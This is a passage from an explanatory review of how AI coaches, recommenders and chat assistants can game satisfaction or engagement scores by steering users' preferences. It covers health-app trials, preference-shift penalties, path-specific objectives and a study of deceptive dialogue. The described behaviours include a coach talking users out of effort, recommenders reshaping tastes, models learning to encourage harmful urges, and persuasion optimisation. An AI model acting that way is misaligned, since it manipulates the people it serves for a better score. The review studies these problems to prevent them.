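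The researchers model annoyance separately. In their model, too many prompts make the app seem less useful, which reduces engagement and later makes exercise itself less appealing. They compared versions of the algorithm on simulated patients built from data from 28 people in an earlier trial. Discounting future rewards by half each week worked worse than discounting them by a tenth each week. Only one of the five learning algorithms did better than sending suggestions at random, and its advantage was clear only when the researchers made the effects of suggestions unusually strong. With so little data, it would also struggle to discover a subtle way of exploiting patients.

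Liking exercise more doesn't guarantee doing more of it. In *Improving Affective Associations With Physical Activity via a Message-Based mHealth Intervention (WalkToJoy)*, 39 people's attitude to physical activity improved by 0.55 points on a seven-point scale over six weeks. Their daily steps rose by only 80, which could easily be chance. The study was small and may have ended before new attitudes had time to change behaviour. But a coach rewarded only for improving attitudes would have scored well, and a chat-based coach might improve them further by telling people that even a few steps around the house count as physical activity.

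### A diabetes programme with and without human coaches

*An AI-Powered Lifestyle Intervention vs Human Coaching in the Diabetes Prevention Program* (Mathioudakis, Lalani and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on how these measures differ. In this year-long trial, researchers randomly referred 368 overweight adults with prediabetes to a fully automated app or a remote programme led by human coaches. Participants succeeded if they avoided diabetes and met one of three targets: losing 5% of their weight, losing 4% and exercising for at least 150 minutes a week, or lowering their blood sugar measure by 0.2 percentage points.

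The table adds figures from the 2026 review *AI-Driven Lifestyle Interventions for Reducing Diabetes Risk* and from EMJ's *AI-led Diabetes Prevention Programme Proves Unsatisfying for Patients*, a report on a follow-up study of the same trial.

| | AI-led | Human-led |
|---|---|---|
| Achieved the main outcome | 31.7% | 31.9% |
| Started the programme | 93.4% | 82.7% |
| Completed the programme | 63.9% | 50.3% |
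| Would have preferred the other programme | 46.5% | 31.5% |

A developer who judged the programmes by health would rate them equal, although the data don't rule out the app being up to 8 percentage points worse. One who judged them by participation would choose the app, and one who judged them by satisfaction would choose the human coaches, who scored higher in every area of a 30-item questionnaire. The app did not try to hold conversations, so these results are weak evidence of how people would rate a chatbot.

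Mathioudakis and colleagues counted everyone they referred, including people who never started. If they had counted only people who completed a programme, and all the successes had been among them, the success rates would have been 50% for the app and 63% for the human coaches. Some people who dropped out probably succeeded too, so the true gap would have been smaller. Still, counting only people who finish favours whichever programme loses more people, so a coach's score should include everyone who asked for help.

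Companies can measure engagement without collecting users' weights, but a coach scored on engagement could lose points for teaching people what they need to know. In *User Engagement and Feature Preferences in an AI-Powered mHealth Intervention*, Lalani, Siew and colleagues (2026) analysed 151 people from the app group. The third who opened the app on the most days had about 2.6 times the odds of success of the third who opened it on the fewest. But motivated people may open an app more often, and early weight loss may keep people interested. App use also declined over the year, and the researchers suggest that some people may have already learned what they needed.

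A learning algorithm chose the app's push notifications and was rewarded or penalized based on how users behaved. Only 29% of those surveyed agreed that the notifications had helped them reach their goals, compared with 50% for the digital scale. The survey took place at the end of the year and may have missed people who had given up earlier.

### A coach that can talk

*Bloom* (Jörke, Chung and colleagues, 2025) tested a coach built on a language model. For four weeks, 54 people used an exercise app with or without the coach, which discussed and helped revise their plans and wrote encouraging messages. Both groups became much more active, taking an average of 1,680 more steps a day.

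People with the coach became more satisfied with how active they were, gaining 1.4 points on a five-point scale, while the other group gained 1.0. But their daily step count rose by 692 fewer steps than the other group's. The standard error of that difference is 432, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 1,540 fewer steps a day to 155 more.

A satisfaction shortcut would produce higher satisfaction without more walking, but so could healthier attitudes toward exercise. Some users learned that gardening counts as exercise, and others stopped punishing themselves for bad days. Jörke and colleagues think such changes may help people stay active in the long run. Activity did seem to fade more slowly among people with the coach, but that difference could also be due to chance, and only a longer study could settle it. The researchers used prompts to guide an existing model and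 did not train it on ratings, so it could not have learned the shortcut from its users.

Bloom shows the weakness of scoring a coach by the current goal. A flower on the phone's lock screen grows as the user completes the week's plan, so halving the plan halves the exercise needed for full bloom. People with the coach completed 87% of their planned exercise, compared with 83% in the other group. They also edited their plans more often. Many edits were sensible, such as moving a walk indoors when it rained, and several users said this flexibility kept them going. But one complained that the AI "kind of was talking me out of doing the work" by offering to reduce it.

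No published trial appears to have trained one coach on user satisfaction and another on outcomes, then compared what happened to users' goals. The closest evidence comes from Williams and colleagues, who simulated therapy sessions in which models learned to encourage users' urges when those users rated encouragement highly. The results suggest that a language-model coach could learn to do the same, but they don't show how readily real people would reward it.

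### Writing the goal down, and deciding how it can change

The simplest safeguard is to record the goal before coaching starts, along with the starting level, the user's reasons and the way to measure progress. Clinical trials already do much of this. In the diabetes trial, the app adjusted its activity goals to each user, but the researchers had fixed the criteria for success in advance, so easier goals in the app could not improve the trial's result.

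The system can then change daily targets freely, because the developer doesn't use them to score it. Liao and colleagues describe an earlier system that set new step goals every week, choosing the goals expected to maximize the user's lowest daily step count in the coming week. An easy goal improves such a system's score only if it gets people to walk more.

The user and the developer also need rules for changing the main goal. An injury or a doctor's advice should change it immediately. If the user simply changes their mind, the assistant should stop pressing, but the developer can keep recording progress towards the original goal. The harder question is what to do with the training score. Each obvious rule has a loophole:

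| What happens to the score after a revision | How a coach could exploit it |
|---|---|
| Measure progress towards the new goal | Persuade users to choose easier goals |
| Leave the user out of the average | Persuade the least successful users to revise their goals |
| Keep the score the user had before | Encourage a revision while the user is doing well, before a likely relapse |

Keeping the earlier score seems the least bad option. It would leave the reassuring coach with its 5%, and it would spare the injured user a coach that gains by pushing. To limit the remaining loophole, the developer could record who first suggested each change and have people review a sample of those the assistant suggested. This would miss some cases, because a coach can also get a user to suggest giving up by asking every morning whether their knee hurts.

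Progress should be measured outside the chat where possible, so that neither the user's wish to please the coach nor the coach's own account of the week affects the score. In the diabetes trial, staff weighed participants and wrist monitors recorded their activity. But such data can be incomplete. In the trial reported in *Effectiveness of a Digital Health Intervention Leveraging Reinforcement Learning*, step data were missing for an average of 20 days out of 168, sometimes because people hadn't opened the app. If people tend to forget the app on days when they walk less, their average step count overstates how much they walk. Wearable devices also can't measure some goals, such as being more patient with one's children.

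Delayed ratings help with such goals. Three months after the request, a developer can show users what they originally asked for and ask how much the coach helped. This is better than asking whether they are satisfied, because someone can be happy with a coach and still admit that they never started running. It works less well for Alice, who may now say that her original worry was silly. The developer also has to ask people who stopped using the coach, or the answers will come mostly from those it pleased.

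### Promises that bind the later self

Alice's instruction to refuse her later requests is a commitment device, a way for people to make it harder to give in later. A milder version is a daily promise to take a walk. In *HabitWalk*, Baretta, Gillmann and colleagues (2024) tested whether prompting people to commit helps them form a walking habit. Every day for 105 days, they gave each of 24 people a 50% chance of a commitment prompt, so they could compare each person's days with and without one. Habits developed very differently between people, so a commitment that suits one user may be useless to another.

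Commitments can easily become paternalistic. Alice might want fast food because she is stuck at an airport, because her doctor has given her good news, or because she has decided that a shorter life with burgers suits her better. An assistant that refuses in all three cases treats her as less competent than the person who wrote the instruction, who knew less about her present life. Refusal also matters more as assistants take over shopping and ordering. If Alice can still walk into a restaurant, a refusal is a small inconvenience, but if she relies on the assistant for most of her food, it is closer to control.

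A fairer commitment would cover a narrow range of requests, expire on a set date and let the user leave after a short wait without giving a reason. A 24-hour wait would give a craving time to pass but wouldn't delay a considered decision for long. Companies should have no stake in the terms, since a company that sells coaching by subscription would benefit if users promised to stick with the programme for a year.

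However, a waiting period doesn't protect Alice against gradual reassurance. An assistant rewarded for her satisfaction has months to persuade her that her health is fine, and by the time she cancels the commitment, she will have no craving to wait out. At the start, she could name someone, such as a friend or her doctor, to talk to before she cancels. That person couldn't overrule her, but would remember why she had asked for help and wouldn't have been exposed to the assistant's reassurance.

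## Can a penalty on preference shifts remove the problem?

The developer of an AI coach can measure progress against the goal a user states, but people who open a video site rarely say what they like. To discourage a recommender from steering them, its developer has to infer their tastes from their clicks, predict how a new recommender would change those tastes, and decide which changes to penalize. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues proposed a way to do all three and include the penalty in the score the recommender is trained on.

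### Inferring tastes from past choices

The method starts with records of the slates a recommender showed and the item the user picked from each. A slate is the set of items shown at one step. As before, *u* stands for the user's preferences, *x* for the chosen item and *u* · *x* for the engagement. The records do not include *u*.

To infer *u*, the researchers assume that a person's chance of picking item *x* is proportional to the item's share of the slate times *e*<sup>β(*x*·*u*)</sup>. Here β measures how consistently people follow their preferences. At β = 0 they ignore their preferences, and at a high β they nearly always pick the item that suits them best.

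A neural network uses a user's history to estimate a probability distribution over the user's current preferences. The choice rule converts this estimate into a prediction of what the user will pick from the next slate. Training adjusts the network until these predictions fit the choices people made.

The developer can then simulate a recommender that nobody has used yet. The new recommender produces a slate, the network predicts the user's choice, and the software adds both to the user's history and repeats the process. Averaging many runs gives an estimate of how the recommender would change the user's tastes.

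An older recommender may already have changed existing users' preferences, and a forecast that starts from their current preferences would miss those changes. The researchers therefore trained another network to infer a user's initial preferences from later choices. The developer can then estimate how the same user's preferences would have changed under a different recommender from the first day.

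### Safe paths and the penalized score

Carroll and colleagues penalize a recommender for departing from two "safe shifts", which are paths of preference change that they trust not to be especially harmful. They don't try to define bad shifts.

On the first path, users keep their initial preferences, *u*<sub>0</sub>, a proposal the researchers call very crude. The second path is the natural preference shift, or how a user's preferences would have changed without the system's steering. Ideally, this would describe someone who could look through everything on offer and had full control over how their tastes developed. No data on such people exist, so the researchers substitute a recommender that shows items at random. A later section discusses whether that baseline can be trusted.

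If π is the recommender's policy, the distance between the preferences it induces and a safe path is

*D*(*u*<sup>π</sup>, *u*<sup>safe</sup>) = Σ E[*x*<sub>t</sub> · *u*<sub>t</sub><sup>π</sup> − *x*<sub>t</sub> · *u*<sub>t</sub><sup>safe</sup>],

where E stands for the average over possible runs and the sum covers every step. Both products use the items that the user actually picked under π. The distance is large when users like those items now but would have found them unappealing if their tastes had followed the safe path.

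The penalized score is engagement minus the two distances, with weights ν<sub>1</sub> and ν<sub>2</sub>. Each distance also contains the engagement term, so the score simplifies, after rescaling, to

Σ E[*x*<sub>t</sub> · *u*<sub>t</sub><sup>π</sup> + ν<sub>1</sub>′ *x*<sub>t</sub> · *u*<sub>0</sub> + ν<sub>2</sub>′ *x*<sub>t</sub> · *u*<sub>t</sub><sup>random</sup>].

The penalties take the form of two extra rewards, one for items that suit the user's initial tastes and one for items that suit the tastes the user would have had with a random feed. In the experiments, these two rewards and the original reward had equal weight.

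The news app from the first section shows the effect. Suppose it offers so many kinds of item that a random feed would almost never show two quiz clips in ten sessions. Both safe paths then leave the user's original taste in place, and the expected numbers of satisfied sessions are:

| Judged by | Ten sessions of news | Ten sessions of quiz clips |
|---|---|---|
| The user's taste at the time | 6.0 | 7.8 |
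| The user's initial taste | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| The taste after a random feed | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| Sum | 18.0 | 13.8 |

Quiz clips score higher on the first row, and news scores higher on the sum. Quizzes would still have the higher sum over ten sessions if each safe path were weighted less than 0.3 times as much as current satisfaction. Over a very long run, that threshold rises to 0.5. The penalty can outweigh the incentive to steer, but not if the gain from changed tastes is large enough. The next section covers training objectives that leave such gains out of the score.

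The random feed can also create tastes. If the app offered only news and quizzes, in equal numbers, a random feed would show the user a second quiz after four sessions on average. The user would acquire the taste for quizzes anyway, and the method would treat it as natural.

### Simulated users on a circle

Researchers cannot observe a real person's true preferences, so they tested the method on simulated users. Each preference and each item is a direction on a circle, and engagement is the cosine of the angle between a user's preference and an item, which is 1 for a perfect match and −1 for opposite directions. Users' preferences start at around 130°. Users expect future slates to resemble the current one and gradually adopt preferences that those slates would satisfy.

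Users' consistency, β, depends on where they are on the circle, with a peak of 1 at 80° and a higher peak of 4 at 270°. Given an even mix of items, a user at 80° is about 7 times as likely to pick a perfect match as its opposite, while a user at 270° is about 3,000 times as likely. Under the choice rule, average engagement with that mix is 0.45 at 80° and 0.86 at 270°. A recommender therefore gains by moving users to 270°, where they are more predictable. With a random feed, most users drift towards 80° instead.

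The researchers generated 10,000 interaction histories of ten steps each and used 7,500 of them to train the user model. They then trained recommenders that could choose among six kinds of slate. The table gives total scores, averaged over 1,000 runs. The first four recommenders trained directly on the simulated users. The last two trained only on the learned user model, and the researchers then scored them on the simulated users.

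| Recommender | Current tastes | Initial tastes | Natural path | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long horizon, penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |
| Long horizon, no penalty, learned model | 6.40 | −1.24 | −1.83 | 3.36 |
| Long horizon, penalty, learned model | 5.48 | 5.61 | 4.43 | 15.52 |

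Users of the unpenalized long-horizon recommender liked what they picked, judged by their tastes at the time (7.49). They would have got almost nothing out of the same items with their initial tastes (−0.08), and would have mildly disliked them with the tastes they would have developed under a random feed (−1.09). The three scores sum to 6.33. This recommender concentrated its users' tastes in one small region of the circle. The myopic recommender pushed them the same way, but less strongly.

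With the penalty, engagement fell to 5.28, but the items also suited the users' initial and natural tastes, and the sum rose to 16.05. Carroll and colleagues call the loss of engagement slight, which is fair relative to the unpenalized myopic recommender, whose engagement was only 8% higher. But a company that already optimizes for long-term engagement would compare it with the unpenalized long-horizon recommender, and the loss would be 30%.

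The last two rows are closer to what a company could do, since a recommender trained on real users might steer them before it learned from the penalty not to. The penalty still worked when the recommender learned from an imperfect simulation of the users: the sum was 15.52 with the penalty and 3.36 without it.

### Reasons for caution about 16.05

The penalized recommender was trained to maximize the sum and then scored highest on it. Its score shows that the training worked, but not that its users were better off, because the simulation has no separate measure of how well their lives went. The ranking also depends on the weights. Someone who gave each safe path less than about 18% of the weight of current engagement would prefer the unpenalized recommender, with its score of 7.49. No experiment can settle what the weights should be. The researchers reply that using ordinary engagement metrics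 already involves such a judgement, because it sets the penalty for preference shifts at zero.

Oddly, the distance measure can be negative. For the penalized long-horizon recommender, the distance from initial tastes is 5.28 − 6.21, or −0.93, because the items suited users' old tastes better than their current ones. The recommender earned credit for this, though users might find its feed slightly out of date.

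A large shift can also go unpenalized. If a user's tastes move from 0° to 90° and the recommender serves items at 45°, the items score 0.71 under both the old tastes and the new, so the distance is zero. The measure tests whether the chosen items would also have suited the safe tastes, which is not quite the same as whether the tastes moved. Carroll and colleagues note that developers could easily substitute another measure.

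A more serious drawback is that the method penalizes any good change that isn't on the list. If the example used string quartets instead of quiz clips, the penalized app would keep serving news to someone who would have been grateful for the quartets. The researchers accept this for the sake of caution. A developer could add more safe paths, but someone, most obviously the user, would have to name the welcome changes in advance.

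The choice rule is another weak point, because only the product of a user's consistency (β) and strength of preference can be inferred from clicks. A user with β = 4 and a mild taste makes exactly the same choices as one with β = 1 and a taste four times as strong. In the simulation, all tastes had the same strength, which removed the ambiguity. In real logs, a user who has become more consistent could look identical to one whose tastes have become stronger.

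When the researchers tested a moderately wrong choice rule, the network's estimates of preferences stayed close to the best possible ones, calculated from the true rules of preference change. Larger errors in the rule made the estimates worse. The moderately wrong rule also predicted choices less well, so a developer could compare rules by how well they fit the data, though that doesn't help when two rules fit equally well. Unlike real people, who can close the app, the simulated users had to pick something from every slate.

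A company would see only the user model's estimates of the sums in the table, not the true values. For the unpenalized recommender trained on the learned model, the estimate was 7.17, more than twice the true 3.36. Most of the error was in the natural path, which the model estimated at 1.48 when the true value was −1.83. For the penalized version, the estimate of 15.15 was close to the true 15.52. The model was least accurate for the recommenders that shifted users' preferences most, perhaps because the resulting preferences were rare in the training data.

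The estimates still ranked the penalized recommenders well above the unpenalized ones, so they are more useful for comparing candidates than for setting a passing score. But the data may have been unusually helpful, since half of the histories came from a recommender that showed an even mix of everything 80% of the time. Logs from a site that has always optimized for clicks would contain much less evidence of how a random feed affects people. To get that evidence, the company might have to give some users a random feed for a while, even though they would enjoy it less.

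Carroll and colleagues deliberately built a simulation in which steering users' preferences increases engagement, and they say this won't be true in every real setting. Where it isn't, the penalty would reduce engagement and prevent very little steering.

### Caps and opposing modules

No one appears to have published a test of this penalty on a recommender with real users. Later researchers have mostly studied variants of it in theory or in simulation.

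Kanwal and Tran replace the penalty with a cap. At each step, a developer would compare the user's expected preferences under the system with those under a baseline policy. The gap at each step could not exceed a fixed limit, and the sum of the gaps over time could not exceed a total budget. The cap prevents a big enough gain in engagement from justifying any shift, as it can under a penalty. The system would still have an incentive to use its whole budget on whichever shift increased engagement most.

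The cap would also have to apply to each user separately, because a recommender could move left-wing users further left and right-wing users further right without changing the average. Kanwal and Tran allow the baseline to vary with the setting, so an educational system might be compared with a human tutor. They leave the baseline, the budget and the measure of distance for others to choose, and they report no experiments.

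Other researchers penalize overuse, which is easier to observe than a preference because a site can measure it in minutes of use. *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives* (Livella, Bolis and colleagues, 2026) pairs a module that earns a point when a user accepts a recommendation with one that earns a point when the user stays away and loses one for prolonged use. In the first version, many simulated users eventually left the platform for good. When both modules learned from every interaction, addiction-like behaviour fell substantially without a loss of engagement. However, a user whose tastes had changed completely would not trigger the penalty if they logged off on time.

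*Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues, 2024) proposes recommendation policies that balance getting clicks against limiting users' tendency to consume harmful content as their interests change. In a simulation based on real film data, these policies did better than the alternatives at achieving both aims. The approach does not require anyone to decide which preferences are safe, but someone has to label the harmful items, and they would probably not label quiz clips as harmful.

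### What a chat assistant would need

A chat assistant writes one answer instead of offering several items to choose from, and the user can type anything in reply, so there are no rejected items from which to infer a preference. A developer could address this by periodically asking users to make the same set of choices, such as whether they would rather spend a free evening with a friend, a book or the assistant. For preferences that nobody can observe directly, Kanwal and Tran similarly suggest comparing how people would act in a fixed situation.

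The developer would also need a model that predicts how an answer will change the user. Language models are poor substitutes for real users here, though they are cheap and played the users in many of the experiments described earlier. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) tested eight models on replies from a Reddit forum where people say which arguments changed their view. Half of the replies had changed someone's view. The models misjudged 41% to 46% of all the replies, which is not much better than guessing. They also agreed with one another far more than with people, so polling several models wouldn't solve the problem.

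Predictions based on real people work better. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would shift a person's political opinion. They used it to choose the reply it predicted would be most persuasive from at least 12 candidates, which made open-source chatbots 2.3 percentage points more persuasive. A penalty would use the same predictor to mark down replies likely to shift opinions, so anyone who builds one for that purpose also builds a tool that can be used for persuasion.

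The safe path also needs a new definition, because an assistant that answered at random would produce gibberish. It could be defined as no conversation at all, or as a conversation with a plain assistant that aims only to answer. These definitions can give different results. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), voice conversations with language models shifted people's opinions even when the models had no instructions to persuade, while people in a control group hardly changed their minds. An ordinary helpful assistant would therefore already incur a penalty if the safe path were no conversation.

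The closest working example in dialogue penalizes false beliefs rather than preference shifts. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) had a model play a seller trying to get a buyer to view a house. After each message, another model estimated what the simulated buyer believed about the house, and training penalized the seller for moving those beliefs away from the truth. Compared with the standard chat version of the model, the measure of false belief fell from 0.49 to 0.11, but task success also fell, from 0.53 to 0.40. As with the recommender, the penalty involved a real tradeoff. The researchers also evaluated the seller on the same measure they had used to train it.

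Abdulhai and colleagues could separate good influence from bad because they could check the listener's beliefs against facts, such as whether a house had a garage. They point out that the size of a change in belief can't show whether the listener has been misled or corrected. Preferences can't be checked against facts in this way, so a penalty on every shift would also discourage useful information. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, chatbots were most persuasive when told to supply facts and evidence, though they also became less accurate as they became more persuasive. An assistant trained not to change users' opinions would make fewer false claims, but it might also leave out true ones that would have changed a user's mind.

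## Can a system be trained to ignore what it gains through the user's preferences?

If a recommender is penalized for changing users' tastes, its score still includes what it gains from the change, so changing them raises the score whenever the gain exceeds the penalty. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes excluding that gain from the score.

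For the news app, this means judging quiz clips by the taste the user would have had anyway. If that is the user's original taste, ten sessions of quiz clips earn 3.0 and ten sessions of news earn 6.0, however much the user comes to enjoy quizzes. The app therefore gains nothing by creating a taste for quizzes, but it isn't penalized for doing so either, because the score has no term for the change in taste.

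### Tracing the routes from action to reward

The proposal relies on causal influence diagrams, which are drawings of a decision problem with arrows from causes to effects. One kind of node stands for the system's decision, another for its reward, and the rest for anything else that matters, such as the user's opinions. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) proves that, in these diagrams, a system can have an incentive to control something only if a chain of arrows runs from the decision to the reward through that thing.

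*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) includes a diagram of a recommender whose choice of posts affects clicks both directly and by changing the user's opinions, so the paper's test for incentives flags those opinions. The test doesn't flag the opinions the user arrived with, which also affect clicks, because the system can't change them. The system would benefit from controlling them if it could, much as a chess program would benefit if its opponent resigned on the first move. The paper uses the chess example to explain why a definition of incentives should leave out things a system has no way to bring about.

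If the diagram has no such chain, there is no incentive, whatever the numbers are. If it has one, whether there is an incentive depends on the numbers. The news app has the same chain over three sessions as over ten, but it gains from steering only over ten.

One can test for an incentive in a particular case by letting the user's tastes develop as they would have under a different action, keeping everything else the same, and checking whether the expected reward changes. Ten sessions of quiz clips yield a reward of 7.8. The same clips would yield 3.0 if the user's taste had developed as it does with news. The remaining 4.8 comes from the change in taste, so the app has an incentive to cause that change.

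Everitt and colleagues also suggested a remedy, later called a frozen preference model. A separate model learns what the user liked before the recommender started choosing posts, and the recommender is rewarded for the clicks this model predicts instead of the clicks it actually gets. The recommender's decisions then can't affect its reward by changing the user's opinions. However, the predictions have to reflect the user's original opinions, and a model trained on ordinary logs would absorb the effects of earlier posts. The researchers therefore suggest predicting how many clicks each post would get if the user saw it on its own.

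### Delicate, but stable

Farquhar and colleagues generalized this idea. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is open to deliberate manipulation and hard to write a reward for. A person's political views are an example, since people disagree about which views are best and it might be unethical to build a ranking of them into a machine. A market price can also be delicate, because the law may forbid trying to influence it.

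Removing a system's incentive to control something delicate is safe only if the thing also meets a third condition, stability. Something is stable if a system that affects it without an incentive to do so is unlikely to cause harm. The researchers compare something both delicate and stable to a puzzle box, which opens easily when pressed the right way in the right places but survives random fumbling, or even use as a mallet.

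They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because most people can think for themselves and other people influence them in many different directions. The experiments with social media feeds give this some support, since many found small effects or none. But X's algorithm did shift opinions, perhaps without having learned to. Tastes in entertainment could easily be less stable than party loyalties, because people have less reason to defend them.

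### An agent, an ice cream and a river

A path-specific objective is a training target that counts only the gains an action brings through permitted causal routes. Let *a* be the action that the developer wants to score and *ā* a default action. *Z*(*a*) stands for how the user's preferences would develop after *a*, and *U* for the total reward. Ordinary training scores the action as

*U*(*a*, *Z*(*a*)),

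while the path-specific objective scores it as

*U*(*a*, *Z*(*ā*)).

The action keeps all its other effects, but the user's preferences develop as they would have under the default. The calculation assumes that the system will continue with its current policy in later steps.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent whose goal is to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person is standing on the short route, next to a river. The person's position is the delicate part of the world.

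| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long way | 1 point, and the game ends | 1 point, and the game ends |
| Take the short way | Nothing happens | 10 points, and the game ends |
| Barge | Person falls in the river, 0 points | Nothing happens |

An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way, scoring 10 points. The path-specific agent calculates its score as if the person will stay on the path whatever it does. Under that assumption, pushing the person wouldn't clear the short way, and taking it would score nothing, so the agent takes the long way for 1 point.

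If the person falls in by accident, the path-specific agent takes the short way and collects the 10 points. The researchers also tested an agent that acts at random a tenth of the time and so sometimes barges by mistake. It averaged 1.43 points, because it used the short way whenever it found the person already in the river. The researchers consider this flexibility desirable in many cases. One drawback is that the agent has no incentive to rescue the person, since the score doesn't reward it.

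A penalty for barging would also work here, as long as it was above 9 points. With a penalty of 5, the ordinary agent would still score 5 points by barging, compared with 1 for going the long way. With the path-specific objective, the designer doesn't have to decide how many points to deduct when a person ends up in the river. This is its main advantage when someone's preferences are at stake.

The incentive still exists in the real world, where the short way is worth 10 points once the person is in the river. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes removing an incentive, for example by restricting what a system can do, from hiding it by training the system on a deliberately inaccurate picture of cause and effect. The path-specific objective hides the incentive, so a company that trained a recommender this way and then picked the version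 with the best engagement in an A/B test could bring it back.

### Three ways to fill in the untouched preferences

To use the objective, a developer needs an estimate of *Z*(*ā*), the preferences the user would have had. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three sources.

| Source | What the developer needs | What they used for simulated readers |
|---|---|---|
| A trusted policy | A simulation of how users would develop under it | A recommender that picks articles at random |
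| A rule for how preferences drift | Knowledge of how they usually change | Each reader's favourite topic grows slightly more appealing at every step |
| A frozen snapshot | A record of preferences at some moment | Preferences at the start |

They consider the trusted policy the most principled choice and treat the other two as shortcuts for when a full simulation isn't possible. In every case, the estimate must not depend on the action the developer is scoring. If the developer used the preferences that the current recommender produces, the result would be ordinary training again. Which policy deserves trust is partly a moral question, which the next section discusses.

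The date of the snapshot also matters. Suppose the app takes one on the first day and never updates it. If the user's friends then get them hooked on quizzes, the app will go on serving news, because quizzes still count as satisfying only 30% of the time. If the app takes a new snapshot before each decision, it will serve the quizzes. But it will also accept any change its own recommendations caused by accident, and many small changes can add up to a large shift that the app had no incentive to produce in any single decision.

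Like the penalty, a score of this kind doesn't reward welcome changes, such as a new taste for string quartets. With a coaching assistant, the developer can allow for some of these changes. If the assistant is scored on the number of steps a user walks, the developer can count gains that come from a growing liking for exercise and exclude those that come from a lowered goal.

### Back to the simulated news site

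Farquhar and colleagues ran a test with simulated readers on Krueger and colleagues' news site. They treated readers' interests as delicate, but not readers' loyalty to the site, because they saw nothing wrong with earning loyalty through good service.

The recommenders still learned to predict clicks in the ordinary way. The only change was that the outer loop, which copies the best recommenders, now ranked them by how they would have scored if users' interests had followed one of the three estimates. The researchers ran each version 100 times from different random starting points, for 2,000 steps each time.

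All three versions slowed the drift in users' interests by similar amounts, though the trusted policy slowed it slightly more than the others. Accuracy did not fall meaningfully, and training took less than 15% longer. Context swapping, Krueger and colleagues' own remedy, reduced drift at first but increased it by the end.

The simulated users' interests shifted anyway, even when the recommender picked articles at random, because these users grow more interested in whatever they see. An accurate recommender shows them the same topics more often, so it shifts their interests faster, whether or not it gains anything from the shift. The researchers therefore call this environment unstable.

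Loyalty shifted about as fast as before, as intended. A recommender can therefore still improve its numbers by keeping the predictable users and losing the rest. To prevent this, a developer would have to treat the make-up of the audience as delicate too, but the recommender would then get no credit for attracting users through good service.

### Influence without an incentive

Suppose the news app adds a third format, a news show with quiz rounds, that satisfies the user in 65% of sessions with their original taste and also creates a taste for quizzes. The show's path-specific score over ten sessions is 6.5, compared with 6.0 for plain news, so the app will choose the show every time. It would make the same choice if the show had no effect on anyone's taste, but the user's taste still changes as much as it would if the show had been selected to change it.

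Carroll and colleagues' 2024 paper on changing reward functions uses a broader definition of an incentive, which counts preference changes that are only side effects. In one example, Derek wants to be a poet but would dislike it once he was one. A system that scores everything by his initial preferences will encourage him to become a poet, which will change what he wants, even though its score doesn't depend on that change. The same can happen when the score uses the preferences he would have developed without the system.

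Someone choosing a training objective needs the narrower definition, which predicts whether a system will look for ways to change people. A user would probably care more about the broader one, which predicts whether people will end up changed.

*Counterfactual control incentives* (Armstrong and Gorman, 2021) raises a more awkward problem, using the example of a mobile game with an incentive to sell players an expensive mace. The mace is no better than a cheaper longsword, and new players know this. But when the game matches a new player against a stronger opponent with a mace, the player loses, starts to overrate maces and buys one. The developer tries to stop this by scoring each match as if the player's ranking of the weapons had not changed.

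The match also teaches the player how to fight with a mace. In the data, players who learn mace fighting always come to overrate maces too, so a learning algorithm can't determine which of the two leads to the purchase. If it attributes the purchase to the skill, the skill serves as a proxy for the preference, and holding the ranking fixed doesn't stop the algorithm from setting up the same matches.

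The developer could also hold the skill fixed, and then anything else that changes with the ranking. A commenter on the post describes this approach and notes that each additional thing held fixed makes the system less able to increase purchases. The problem would be worse with real preferences, because what people want is closely tied to what they know, whom they follow and how they spend their evenings.

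The researchers who developed the diagrams agreed in reply that a system could influence things it had no incentive to control. They had already changed their term to "instrumental control incentive" to make this clearer. Armstrong thought the danger went beyond side effects, since a system can learn to behave exactly as if it were manipulating people on purpose.

### Why experiments can't supply the score

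More data would help separate a skill from a preference, but experiments alone cannot in general determine the path-specific score for effects that take more than one step. Farquhar and colleagues base this point on a result that Avin, Shpitser and Pearl proved in 2005.

The problem arises when an event lies on both a permitted route and a blocked route. Suppose the app shows a quiz clip today, and the default would have been a news item. Some users stay for a second item. Staying affects tomorrow's session by a permitted route, because users who stay save something to finish, and by a blocked route, because staying shapes their taste. To score the quiz clip, the developer has to know whether a user stays after the clip, for the permitted route, and whether the same user would have stayed after the news item, for the blocked route.

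An experiment can show each user only one of the two items, a quiz clip or a news item. Suppose half of users stay after the quiz clip and half stay after the news item, and tomorrow's session satisfies only people who have both the saved item and the taste that comes from staying. The score is 50% if the same people would stay after either item, and 0% if no one would stay after both. Every experiment would give the same results in these two cases. Showing both items to the same person on different days wouldn't distinguish them, because the first day may have changed the person.

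In a simulation, the developer can rerun the same user with the same random numbers and see both outcomes. With real people, the developer sees only one outcome and has to make an assumption about the other. Treating the two groups as unrelated, for instance, would give 25%.

As long as the filled-in preferences don't depend on the system's action, a wrong estimate may make the recommendations worse, but it gives the system no reason to change the user's preferences. However, the developer has to trust the model of the user, and Armstrong and Gorman's mace example shows how that model can reintroduce the incentive through something else.

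### Where are the preferences in a conversation?

In the simulated news site, each user's interests are a row of numbers that the researchers can replace. A chat assistant's training signal has no such record of the user's preferences. The user reads an answer, perhaps changes their mind about something, and gives it a thumbs up. A path-specific score would need the rating the user would have given after reading the answer if it had not changed their preferences.

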